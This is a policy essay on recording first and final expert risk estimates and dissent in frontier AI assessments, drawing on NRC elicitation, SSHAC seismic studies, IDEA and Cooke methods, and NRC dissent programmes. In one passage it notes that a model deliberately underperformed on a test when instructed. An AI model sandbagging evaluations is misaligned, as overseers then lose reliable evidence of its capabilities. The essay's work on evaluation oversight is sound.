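NRC staff drew partly on an expert elicitation that their contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, had run in 1993. It covered the future climate around Yucca Mountain, which could affect how well the site contained waste but could not be measured thousands of years ahead. According to *The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program*, the exercise was meant to help the NRC prepare to review the Department of Energy's assessments, partly by exploring ways to produce and combine probability judgements.

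The experts gave probability distributions for features of the climate and estimated how probable different futures were. Kotra and colleagues later cited the Center's 1993 report as an example of how to choose participants from a list of nominees, and attached the lessons learned to their own guidance. The regulator had therefore tried the procedure before recommending it to an applicant. It would be sensible for the AI Office to do the same.

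Suppose, as an invented example, that experts in such an exercise under the 1996 guidance had to judge whether average rainfall will at least double at some time in the next 10,000 years. The record would give a reviewer the definition of "average" and how long the increase has to last, since a single wet decade should probably not count. It would also list the climate studies that every expert received.

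One expert first puts the chance at 10%. After hearing a colleague's argument about past ice ages, this expert raises it to 25% and explains why. The colleague says 20%. A third expert stays at 3% and argues that conditions during the ice ages are a poor guide to the future. The combined estimate, an equally weighted average of the three, is 16%. Without the third expert it would be 22.5%.

A reviewer with this record can see that the dispute is about how much the ice ages reveal, and can ask another climatologist about it. The reviewer can also calculate whether the site would still comply at 25%. If it would, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the applicant had reported only 16%, the reviewer would not know that anyone had disagreed or why.

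### Earthquakes, and reviewers who watch

In the 1980s, two major studies used expert judgement to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute asked a committee to work out how to conduct such studies more consistently. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published its recommendations in 1997, and its initials, SSHAC, became the name of the process. In 2012, the NRC published a practical guide based on experience with the process. The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018.

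Unlike an ordinary elicitation, the SSHAC process doesn't assume that experts arrive with answers. A technical integration team first evaluates the available data, models and methods. It then builds its own model, which should include a best estimate and the full range of technically sound interpretations. Resource experts help the team by explaining a set of data impartially, while proponent experts argue for a particular theory and answer objections. A team member can temporarily act as a proponent, but must make the change of role clear to everyone and then return to being impartial.

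The team may leave out a theory that somebody defends, but it must explain why. It shouldn't give a token weight to an idea it considers indefensible just to look inclusive. The same rule is useful for recording dissent, because a complete list of objections isn't much help if it doesn't show which ones the assessors took seriously.

There are four levels of study:

- At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and at least two peer reviewers follow the work.
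- Level 2 adds contact with outside experts, and a preliminary calculation on which the reviewers comment.
- Level 3 has a larger team, usually four to seven reviewers, three formal workshops and several working meetings.
- At Level 4, individual experts or small expert teams each build a separate model, and a facilitator combines the models, usually with equal weights.

Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3. After the Fukushima disaster, operators of American nuclear plants used Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards. The lighter levels are also used. For example, NRC staff took part in a Level 2 study, published in 2021, of how the ground at a site changes earthquake shaking.

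At every level, peer reviewers join while the study is under way. In a Level 3 study, they comment on the project plan and the choice of team, attend the workshops and send written comments after each one. Some also observe the working meetings. At the third workshop, they question the team about its preliminary model. After reviewing the draft report, they state in a closure letter whether the team followed the process, captured the range of defensible interpretations and justified its choices. The team should answer their comments on the draft in writing.

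The reviewers judge whether the team considered the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons, but they don't have to agree with the model. NRC favours involving reviewers early because a serious omission found at the end could mean repeating almost the whole study. METR, by contrast, began its review of the February survey only after Anthropic had released the AI model.

The NRC recommends that regulators attend the workshops as observers, with time for questions at the end of each day, and have a say in the level of study. They can then check whether the team answered the reviewers' early concerns and considered alternative views, but attending doesn't commit them to accepting the result.

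No numerical test can prove that a SSHAC team has captured the right range of interpretations. The NRC points out that if such a test existed, nobody would need the study. So confidence has to come from the quality of the process and the reviewers' endorsement. Much the same is true of judgements about frontier AI, although how much confidence an endorsement justifies depends on the reviewers' knowledge and independence.

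### Two warnings about records

The NRC's SSHAC guidance recommends that teams avoid documenting their preliminary models in detail in the report, which seems to conflict with keeping first estimates. Someone who has spent weeks writing up an early model may become reluctant to abandon it, even when the workshop discussion gives good reasons to. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value.

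The advice makes sense for a long technical defence of an early model, but it is hardly a reason to avoid writing down "10%, mainly because of the virology results" before a meeting. A note like that takes a minute and leaves its author with little to defend. A developer could keep the first estimate short and ask for the full argument only with the final one.

The NRC generally considers Level 3 and Level 4 studies equivalent in the confidence they give a regulator, although they record expert judgement differently. A Level 4 study includes each expert's own report in an appendix, whereas a Level 3 team develops one model together, so a reader may not learn what each member would have concluded alone. Individual estimates are evidently not the only way to make group judgement trustworthy. Level 3 relies more on open debate, a team that can defend every choice, and independent reviewers who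 observe the process. A developer that kept only a joint conclusion and allowed no independent observers would have neither safeguard.

The NRC is also concerned that experts may be influenced by knowing which answer would be convenient. If the company funding a study has already chosen a reactor designed for a certain strength of shaking, the experts may drift towards an estimate that the reactor can withstand. The guidance therefore suggests presenting early calculations only in relative terms, so that the team can see which assumptions matter most without seeing the actual hazard level. AI assessors choosing a scoring rule could similarly learn that the treatment of refusals changes a score by 27 percentage points without learning which side of the pass mark the model is on.

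### What could work for AI

Time is the most obvious obstacle to running a study with three workshops for every model. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 between February and June 2026, and METR needed more than seven weeks to review one part of one report. Such a study would either delay releases considerably or become a formality.

A better arrangement would follow the earthquake guidance. Some SSHAC studies cover a whole region, and engineers later refine them for a particular site. When new evidence appears, a small Level 1 study helps determine whether to keep the existing study, revise part of it or replace it. AI developers could likewise sponsor a thorough joint study of questions that outlast any one model, such as what prevents a novice from making a biological weapon. For each release, a small team would judge what the new model changes. Since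 AI develops much faster than geology, the joint study would need frequent updates, but most of its record would remain useful.

Independent experts are also scarce. Writing about nuclear waste, Kotra and colleagues accept that most people who know a narrow subject may have worked for an interested party. They recommend disclosing such ties and balancing the panel instead of excluding everyone who has them. The problem is worse in one respect for AI, because nearly all the people who know an unreleased model best work for its developer. Outsiders can still judge many of the questions. A virologist can say whether a test resembles real laboratory work without months of experience with Astra, provided the developer shares enough of the test.

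It is harder to define what the experts should estimate. A seismologist can estimate how often shaking will exceed a certain acceleration, but "able to replace an entry-level researcher" has no unit of measurement, and Anthropic's employees understood it in different ways. Breaking the question down helps. Experts could estimate the chance that a model, given a week and no human help, will complete at least eight of ten specified research projects. They would still have to judge, as a separate question, whether those projects represent the whole job.

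Cooke's seed questions need known answers, and AI model tests can supply some quickly. Assessors could predict a range for a model's score before anyone runs the test, then compare it with the result days later. Over several releases, a regulator would learn which assessors gave ranges that were too narrow. The comparisons would be less useful for judging how well assessors predict what a determined attacker could do, because that requires different knowledge from predicting test scores.

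Models also differ from geological faults because they may deliberately underperform in a test, as Astra did when instructed to. A dossier for AI experts should therefore include evidence about whether the model underperformed deliberately, which has no equivalent in a seismic database.

AI developers employ their own assessors, but this is less of a barrier than it may appear. The NRC also lets an applicant use its own staff as experts, and the company that needs a hazard study normally pays for it. The NRC's safeguards are disclosure of interests, balanced panels and independent reviewers who can see the work in progress. AI developers could adopt these measures without handing over the final decision. The AI Office could also ask to observe a few important meetings, such as the one where a team sets its pass marks. Its staff would have to distinguish, as the NRC does, between observing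 a process and approving the result, since a developer might otherwise present their attendance as approval.

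## Why keep each person's first estimate as well as the final one?

Discussion tends to bring estimates closer together, sometimes because people have learned something and sometimes because they would rather not argue. If a developer keeps only the final estimates, a regulator can't tell how much people agreed before the discussion. Even an observer at the meeting can't hear what people believed when they came in.

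### How discussion changes estimates

Discussion can improve estimates because people know different things. A virologist may know that a certain laboratory step usually fails, and a security engineer may know how often users get past a model's refusals. Discussion can also reveal that someone has misread the question, which can cause larger errors than a lack of knowledge does.

For *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues recruited 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), people estimate privately, discuss each other's anonymous estimates, and then privately estimate again. The organisers average the second estimates, so people never have to agree.

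The true figure was 0.14 starfish per survey tow. One participant first predicted 60, then noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. Another, who had been wrong about where the reef was, also revised their estimate down to 4.

Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved in only about half of the cases where they changed, but their ranges became more reliable. Their 80% ranges, which should contain the true value 80% of the time, contained it 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it. The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the questions twice.

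Discussion can also make estimates worse. People may anchor on the first number they hear, defer to whoever is senior or sounds sure, or give way because the meeting has to end with a decision. Deferring to confident people is especially unwise. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

The best-known evidence of harm from sharing estimates is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), an experiment with 144 people on simple estimation tasks. When participants learned what others had estimated, their answers became more alike, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, yet participants became more confident. This could mislead a regulator, who would normally be reassured by a narrow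 range and a confident panel.

In other experiments, feedback or discussion improved accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the 2011 result surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in a 2005 Delphi experiment that people became more accurate with feedback than without it, whether the feedback consisted of statistics or arguments. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports that combining the conclusions of a few small debates gave better answers than averaging a large crowd, and that there was little gain without deliberation.

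These results may not conflict. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to reproduce the results of an earlier experiment, and finds that the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Moving towards the middle helps when most people are roughly right and a few are far off, but it removes the only correct answer when most people share an error that one person has noticed. Nobody can check afterwards which kind of group it was unless the first estimates were kept.

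The participants in these experiments also had little reason to prefer one answer to another. Assessors at an AI company may have a release date to meet, a manager in the room and shares in the company, so the pressure on them to agree is probably stronger.

### Five assessors and a 10% line

Suppose five assessors estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a specified harm within a year. The developer has said it will add safeguards if the panel's estimate is 10% or more. The assessors first write down 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%. After an hour's discussion, they write 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 10%, in the same order.

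There are several ways to turn five estimates into one. The mean is their sum divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of odds method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

| Rule | First estimates | Final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | 5% |
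| Median | 5% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7% | 4.5% |

Only the mean of the first estimates is above the line. The assessor who said 40% contributes 8 of its 12 percentage points. The mean is a sensible choice if each assessor is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 40% deserves serious attention. The median is the same whether the highest estimate is 11% or 90%, which limits the effect of a misread question but also of a well-founded warning. The geometric mean of odds falls in between. No rule is best for every purpose, so the developer should choose one before anyone has seen the estimates, so that it can't pick the rule that gives the answer it wants.

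The regulator's view of this panel depends on what the developer kept.

| What the developer kept | What a regulator could learn | What the regulator would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "The panel judged the risk to be below the line" | The verdict | How close it was, and whether anyone disagreed |
| The final mean, 5% | The estimate is half the level of the line | One assessor still says 10% |
| All five final estimates | Four assessors are at 5% or below and one is at the line | The first mean was above the line |
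| First and final estimates, without showing whose they are | The mean fell from 12% to 5%, and somebody gave up an estimate of 40% | Where that person ended up |
| Each person's first and final estimates, with reasons | Who moved, how far, and the explanation they gave | Whether the explanation is the real one |

Even the fullest record leaves open whether the fifth assessor changed their estimate to correct a mistake or because of social pressure. They may have been estimating the risk over the model's whole lifetime until a colleague pointed out that the question was about one year. Or they may have been the most junior person in a meeting that the head of the product team opened by explaining what a delay would cost. Both cases would produce the same ten numbers, and could even produce the same written reason, such as "persuaded by the discussion of safeguards".

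The fall in the mean after discussion isn't suspicious by itself. When most estimates of a harm are close to zero, an outlier can only be high, so a panel that converges towards the middle estimate will usually lower its mean. This happens whether people have learned something from the discussion or just given in to the group. But a developer who always uses the mean after discussion will tend to get lower numbers than one who uses the mean before it.

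A specific reason is more useful than a general one because someone can check it. For example, they can compare "I had assumed a lifetime, not a year" with the question sheet. If the regulator had the first estimates, it would at least know to ask the fifth assessor about the change.

### From 75% to 30%

Something very similar happened in a real study of AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. The researchers, mostly from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They described five exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for testing AI models, and asked for each one how likely the group would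 be to succeed if that were the hardest exercise the model could solve.

For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. On the easiest exercise, one expert first estimated 75% and revised this to 30% after the discussion. Nobody else's first estimate was above 35%. The published table doesn't include reasons for either of this expert's estimates.

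That one change accounts for most of the fall in the mean of the table's seven estimates, from about 35% to about 28%. Compared with the 25% baseline, the AI model's apparent contribution shrinks from ten percentage points to less than three. The expert may well have misread the question. Murray and colleagues found that some participants had, and excluded two people's answers for that reason. But being 40 points above everyone else is also uncomfortable, and that may have prompted the change. The team deserves credit for publishing both numbers, since few readers would otherwise have known that the estimate had changed.

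The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles and that real malware work is much messier. On the fourth exercise, group A's mean rose from 52% to 58% after discussion, while group B's stayed at about 33%. One member of group A went from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. Discussion therefore brought the members of group A closer together and moved them further from group B. By the last exercise, the final means were 72% for group A and 38% for group B.

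A developer that had convened only group A would have had a fairly united panel and a high estimate. If it had convened only group B, the panel would have been even more united and the estimate about half as large. Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its estimate is right after the members have spent an hour persuading each other.

The order of the exercises also affected the first estimates. Before giving an estimate for the last exercise, a member of group B wrote that the earlier discussion had changed how they thought about the question. That member's first estimate was therefore not independent of the group. To avoid this, a developer could collect everyone's first estimates on all the questions before any discussion.

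### How larger AI risk models combine estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), by much the same team, sets out a fuller method and applies it to cyberattacks. The method breaks a risk into the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. For each quantity, experts following IDEA give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss these first answers and then revise them.

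To calculate the overall risk, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws every quantity from that expert's final ranges. This keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, or 10 successes, and another expects 10 attacks with a 1% success rate, or 0.1 successes. The average of their conclusions is about 5 successes. Averaging their inputs first would give 55 attacks with a 5.5% success rate, or about 3 successes. The record of a combined estimate should therefore include the order in which the numbers were multiplied and averaged, as well as the numbers themselves.

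The method also checks whether experts simply accept what they are given. The team falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who had no manager waiting for the answer. A developer could easily run the same test.

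In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the method for nine kinds of attack. They invited 43 experts, and nine took part. The work was so demanding that these nine experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, which required up to 50 estimates per expert in each round. Between the rounds, the experts met online for a discussion run by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

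The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Among the probabilities, one of the most disputed was the chance of getting a victim to pay. Some experts thought that a model good at hacking would also be a persuasive negotiator. Others pointed out that victims often follow a fixed company policy on ransoms, and that police negotiators would be far better than the AI.

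Murray and colleagues tested whether experts who are far from the rest of the group express more uncertainty, by comparing each expert's distance from the group's mean with the width of that expert's range. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as people in the middle. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which seems right.

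For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts. In the scenario where the two could be compared, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. A developer that replaces its human panel with AI models should therefore record that it did so.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the human estimates and the reasons for them. Both people and AI panellists moved towards the panel's average between rounds, but people mentioned the average less often in their reasons; "they just do not write it down". Written reasons are therefore a poor substitute for the two estimates, because someone may sincerely credit the arguments for a new number and leave out the influence of everyone else's numbers.

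Panellists' reasons are still worth recording. In the same ransomware scenario, the AI panellists' estimates of the ransom were too low, and Lorenz and Fritz found out why by reading the panellists' reasoning. The question sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the AI panellists had multiplied the two, but the question was about the size of a payment once a victim had decided to pay. After the researchers reworded the question, the underestimate largely disappeared for one of the two models.

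In the AI panels, the first estimates were also a better guide to uncertainty than the final ones. Feedback cut the average difference between "experts" played by the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, without any comparable gain in knowledge. Nobody has shown that the same is true of an AI company's human assessors, but a panel that reports only its narrow final range could easily appear to know more than it does.

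### Whose estimate should count for more?

So far each assessor has had equal weight. Giving senior people more weight would be hard to justify, because in the Great Barrier Reef experiment neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Cooke's method instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, put the usual number of questions at about ten.

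An expert's low, middle and high values for each question are the points below which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the shares of *N* questions in which the truth actually fell into each interval *s*₁ to *s*₄. The calibration score is

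C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) )

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard way to measure how far results stray from expectations by chance. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is close to 1 for a well-calibrated expert and close to 0 for a badly calibrated one.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so there is also an information score. For each question it is

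I = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that the expert's interval takes up. The plausible range is usually a little wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value. The analyst averages this score over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher. As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the two scores combine into the expert's weight. The usual way is to multiply them and give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

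Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first is cautious, and the true answer falls five times in each of the two middle intervals and never outside the range, which gives a calibration score of about 0.55. The second gives narrow ranges, and the true answer falls three times below the range, three times above it, and twice in each middle interval, which gives a calibration score of about 0.002. If the first expert's ranges typically cover half of the plausible range and the second's cover a tenth, their information scores are about 0.37 and 1.76. The second expert is much more precise, but the first gets over 98% of the combined weight.

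There is good evidence that this severity helps. In 26 of 33 studies done after 2006, performance weights beat equal weights on test questions the analysts had not used to calculate the weights. If neither approach were better, a result at least this one-sided would occur about once in a thousand times.

The method has drawbacks, though. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) argues that suitable test questions are hard to choose and add considerably to the experts' work. It also notes that one expert often ends up with all the weight. A company's safety panel might then ignore its only virologist when estimating a biological risk, because they happened to do badly on ten questions. A reasonable compromise is to calculate and keep both an equally weighted estimate and a performance-weighted one. If the first is 12% and the second is 4%, the regulator should know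 that the decision depends on trusting one or two people's test results.

Estimates can also be scored only if the answer eventually becomes known, and a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence of whose estimate was right. The steps in a risk model are even harder to score. Lorenz and Fritz point out that the chance of success for an attacker with specified abilities is a rate under assumed conditions, and a single real attack is compatible with many different rates.

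They therefore used related questions with known answers. They asked five AI models to predict how well various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity tests, without showing the models the score they were predicting. The two most advanced models were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. But the ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test, so a reader who treated those ranges as near-certain limits would often have been wrong.

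A developer that tests its human assessors in this way could score their first and final estimates separately to learn whether its meetings make people more accurate, at least about test scores. If the final estimates were no closer to the truth than the first ones, the developer would have a reason to change how it runs its discussions, or to base its decisions on what people wrote before the discussion.

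## How should disagreement be recorded?

A record of first and final estimates captures disagreement about how likely something is. It can miss objections to how a company tested for a risk or what it decided to do, because those objections don't necessarily change anyone's estimate.

### Estimates, methods and decisions

If five assessors put a risk at 1% and a sixth puts it at 43%, the average is 8%, the same as if all six had said 8%. The record therefore needs each assessor's estimate and the reason for it, which can be recorded without deciding who is right.

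Even a full list of estimates can leave out objections to a method. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence for it. If METR had been on a panel that recorded only numbers, the record would have shown its agreement but not its objection. This kind of objection needs an entry that identifies the faulty test or assumption and proposes a remedy, with a reply from whoever chose the method.

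An assessor may also accept both the tests and an estimate of 5%, but think that 5% is too high for a release. Another may think the company is restricting a harmless model. These objections are about the decision, so the person who makes it should answer them. If the form only has room for a number, an assessor who wants stronger safeguards has a reason to write a higher number than they believe.

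### Refusing to sign a draft

The NRC has one procedure for objecting to a draft and another for challenging a position it has already adopted. The first is the non-concurrence process, for employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a document and don't agree with it. The NRC (2020) sets out these steps:

1. The employee normally has to discuss the problem informally before filing anything.
2. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and any alternatives they propose. They can ask for a written answer.
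3. The supervisor reads the form and signs it, adding comments if the employee wants a written answer. A supervisor who agrees can join the objection.
4. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, so that the NRC answers the objection the employee actually made. The coordinator then writes an evaluation that "an independent reader" could follow.
5. Everyone who has to approve the document receives the form. People who have already approved it can change their minds.
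6. An executive senior to the person issuing the document reviews the objection and signs the form. The document normally can't go out before then.

The NRC keeps the form even if the employee drops the objection. The form's cover sheet records whether the employee came to agree, agreed with some of the changes but still objected, or did not change their view. If the employee ends up agreeing, the document itself does not show the dispute, but the form still records the earlier view. When a document goes to the agency's commissioners, the form has to go with it.

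However, an employee who disagrees can ask to come off the list of approvers instead of objecting, and the NRC then deletes their entry from the official copy. The supervisor has to tell the person issuing the document about the disagreement, but an outsider may find no record of it in the file. The process also can't start until a formal draft is circulating. In an AI assessment, that would often be too late to object to a pass mark before anyone had seen the scores.

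### Challenging a settled position

The NRC's differing professional opinion programme lets employees and contractors challenge positions the agency has already adopted (NRC, 2023). The objector describes the position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency doesn't change it, and can nominate reviewers. The review panel normally has three members, including one of the nominees. Its chair can't be the objector's supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and the panel should, if possible, exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position.

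The panel writes a report, but a senior manager makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. Employees can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if their office reports to the commission. Contractors can't appeal. The case file contains the original objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal, and the NRC has to keep it for 30 years.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* criticises the make-up of the panels because the other two members can outvote the objector's one nominee. But a panel that the objector controlled would be no more impartial. The objection stays in the file beside the panel's reasons, so a later reader can at least judge whether the panel dealt with it.

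An outsider can tell from the NRC's list of documents in a 2008 case who had to respond to an objection and how long they took, without opening any of the documents. The case concerned how the agency should close a generic safety issue. The objection went to the responsible manager in a memo on 16 October 2008, and a panel was in place by 4 November. The panel reported on 19 March 2009, the manager decided on 27 May, and the list includes an appeal dated 23 June.

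That decision took more than seven months, and the current target is 135 business days, which is still about six months. AI developers release models too often to wait that long each time. The non-concurrence process would suit them better before a release, because it follows the document's own timetable. They could use the slower procedure for disputes about thresholds and test methods, which usually outlast any one model.

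### When a decision-maker overrules the reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, puts more of the burden on the decision-maker. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed the NRC's two programmes and compared them with other organisations' procedures, using a consultant's 2013 report. At the FDA's centre for drug evaluation, the main contact for staff with differing opinions was an ombudsman, an official who helps to settle disputes. Staff could also take a dispute to the next level of management. A decision-maker who went against a recommendation had to write a memo explaining why.

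A similar rule would be useful at OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework doesn't explicitly require the leadership to record internally why it rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The rule would add little work, because the leadership would have to write a memo only when it disagreed with the group. But it wouldn't help a member whose view the group had rejected before making its recommendation. That person would need something like the NRC's form.

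Harrison also reports that the FDA's staff survey results improved because the agency made differing opinions much more visible, and recommends that the NRC do more to publicise the outcomes of its own cases. Harrison gives no figures for the FDA, so this is only weak evidence that openness helps.

### Who uses the procedures, and what happens to them

Most NRC staff would be willing to use these programmes, but a substantial minority fear the consequences. The agency released an internal study of reprisal in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In 1994, only 25% of the employees who answered a survey thought the climate for filing a differing professional opinion was favourable. The proportion of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but did not change significantly after 2009.

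In the 2015 survey, about 62% of respondents were willing to use one of the two programmes, about 15% were not, and the rest were unsure. Of the unwilling, 82% (about 12% of all respondents) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The survey had no question about why the others were unsure.

People who had objected described much worse experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covers a survey of dissenters in which three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are the perceptions of a small group, some of whom had been overruled. However, the NRC's inspector general had found in 2010 that several employees got lower ratings right after they filed dissents, but could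 not establish that filing was the cause.

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two programmes and found that people who had filed objections worried mainly about whether the process worked, while the managers who had to answer the objections worried mainly about efficiency. The NRC has since added a stage called rapid resolution, in which a programme manager tries to settle the dispute by bringing the two sides together.

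Settling disputes early saves time and probably spares some people a bad experience, but it can leave outsiders less to read. The NRC doesn't require written records of the informal discussions that normally precede a differing professional opinion. Harrison acknowledges that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff resolve in their ordinary work. An AI developer that copied the formal procedure without keeping first estimates would also be unable to tell how many disagreements its staff had settled informally.

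The NRC also has not finished repairing its procedures. Congress required it to report on how it was following up the reprisal study. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop that still included a session on improving how the agency handles dissent.

### What exists for frontier AI

AI developers have nothing comparable in their published rules. Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of what would indicate one:

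- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Those who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company reminds workers every year of its whistleblower policy.
- It doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

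These are only examples, and none of them involves keeping an objection or the reply to it.

The NRC's experience suggests caution with two of these indicators. The results of an all-staff survey can look healthy even when the few people who have objected believe they suffered for it, so a regulator should ask about those people separately. Heavy use of a reporting channel is also hard to interpret because, as Harrison points out, the number of objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

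Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and one option must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer's conduct, a board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to protect these staff from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

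Anthropic has a stronger rule for outsiders' disagreements. When it commissions an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers must say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, and why. It could ask the same of the employees who draft the report.

Staff can also go to the authorities. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblowing channel that allowed anonymous communication, because existing legal protections were limited. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Illinois's new law will also protect whistleblowers.

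### Reporting misconduct and recording disagreement

All these channels exist mainly for reporting danger or wrongdoing. Someone who uses one is usually accusing a colleague or the company, and an investigator then decides whether the accusation is true. An assessor who only rates a risk higher than everyone else isn't accusing anyone, so an investigator would probably find no breach and close the case without deciding whose estimate was better supported.

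Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use a non-concurrence form to record disagreement, but not to allege fraud or misconduct. Those allegations go to the inspector general. AI developers also need both a record of disagreement and a separate way to report misconduct. A routine record, written before the decision, lets assessors object without accusing anyone. But managers usually control that record, so an employee who thinks a manager has altered it needs to be able to report this to someone else.

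### Would people be less honest if their names were attached?

The main argument against recording dissent is that people will keep quiet if their names are attached to it. The NRC's surveys support this to some extent. AI company employees may be even more reluctant to speak up if they hold shares in the company or expect a court to read the record.

At the NRC, though, a person has to volunteer to object, which makes them stand out. A developer could instead ask every assessor, every time, whether they object to the method or to the decision, so that objecting would be routine. Recording each "no" would also make it harder for an assessor to claim later that they had always had doubts. The NRC's surveys don't test this approach or compare named objections with anonymous ones, so it is unclear how much of the fear it would remove.

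Asking everyone whether they disagree could encourage objections made for show. A cautious employee might add a vague warning to every assessment for self-protection in case something went wrong. A company might also welcome a few harmless objections, because a file without any looks suspicious.

The best defence against self-serving objections is to ask for details. Writing "I am worried about misuse" takes little effort, but others can check an assessor's claim that refusals should count as failures on the tacit knowledge test and that this would put GPT-6 Astra below the pass mark. Over several releases, a regulator could also see whether one person objects to everything, or whether objections ever change anything. Dismissing an objection because of the assessor's motives would be a mistake, since a self-serving objection can still be correct. The NRC tells its panels not to consider motives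 at all.

### Named, coded and anonymous records

A developer can attach names to estimates and objections, leave them anonymous, or use codes. With codes, one person might appear in every record as "Assessor 4", while someone outside the management chain keeps the list matching codes to names.

| Record | What a regulator can do | What it costs the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Question the person, check their expertise and interests, and follow their judgements over time | Some people will soften or withhold objections, and the regulator won't know which |
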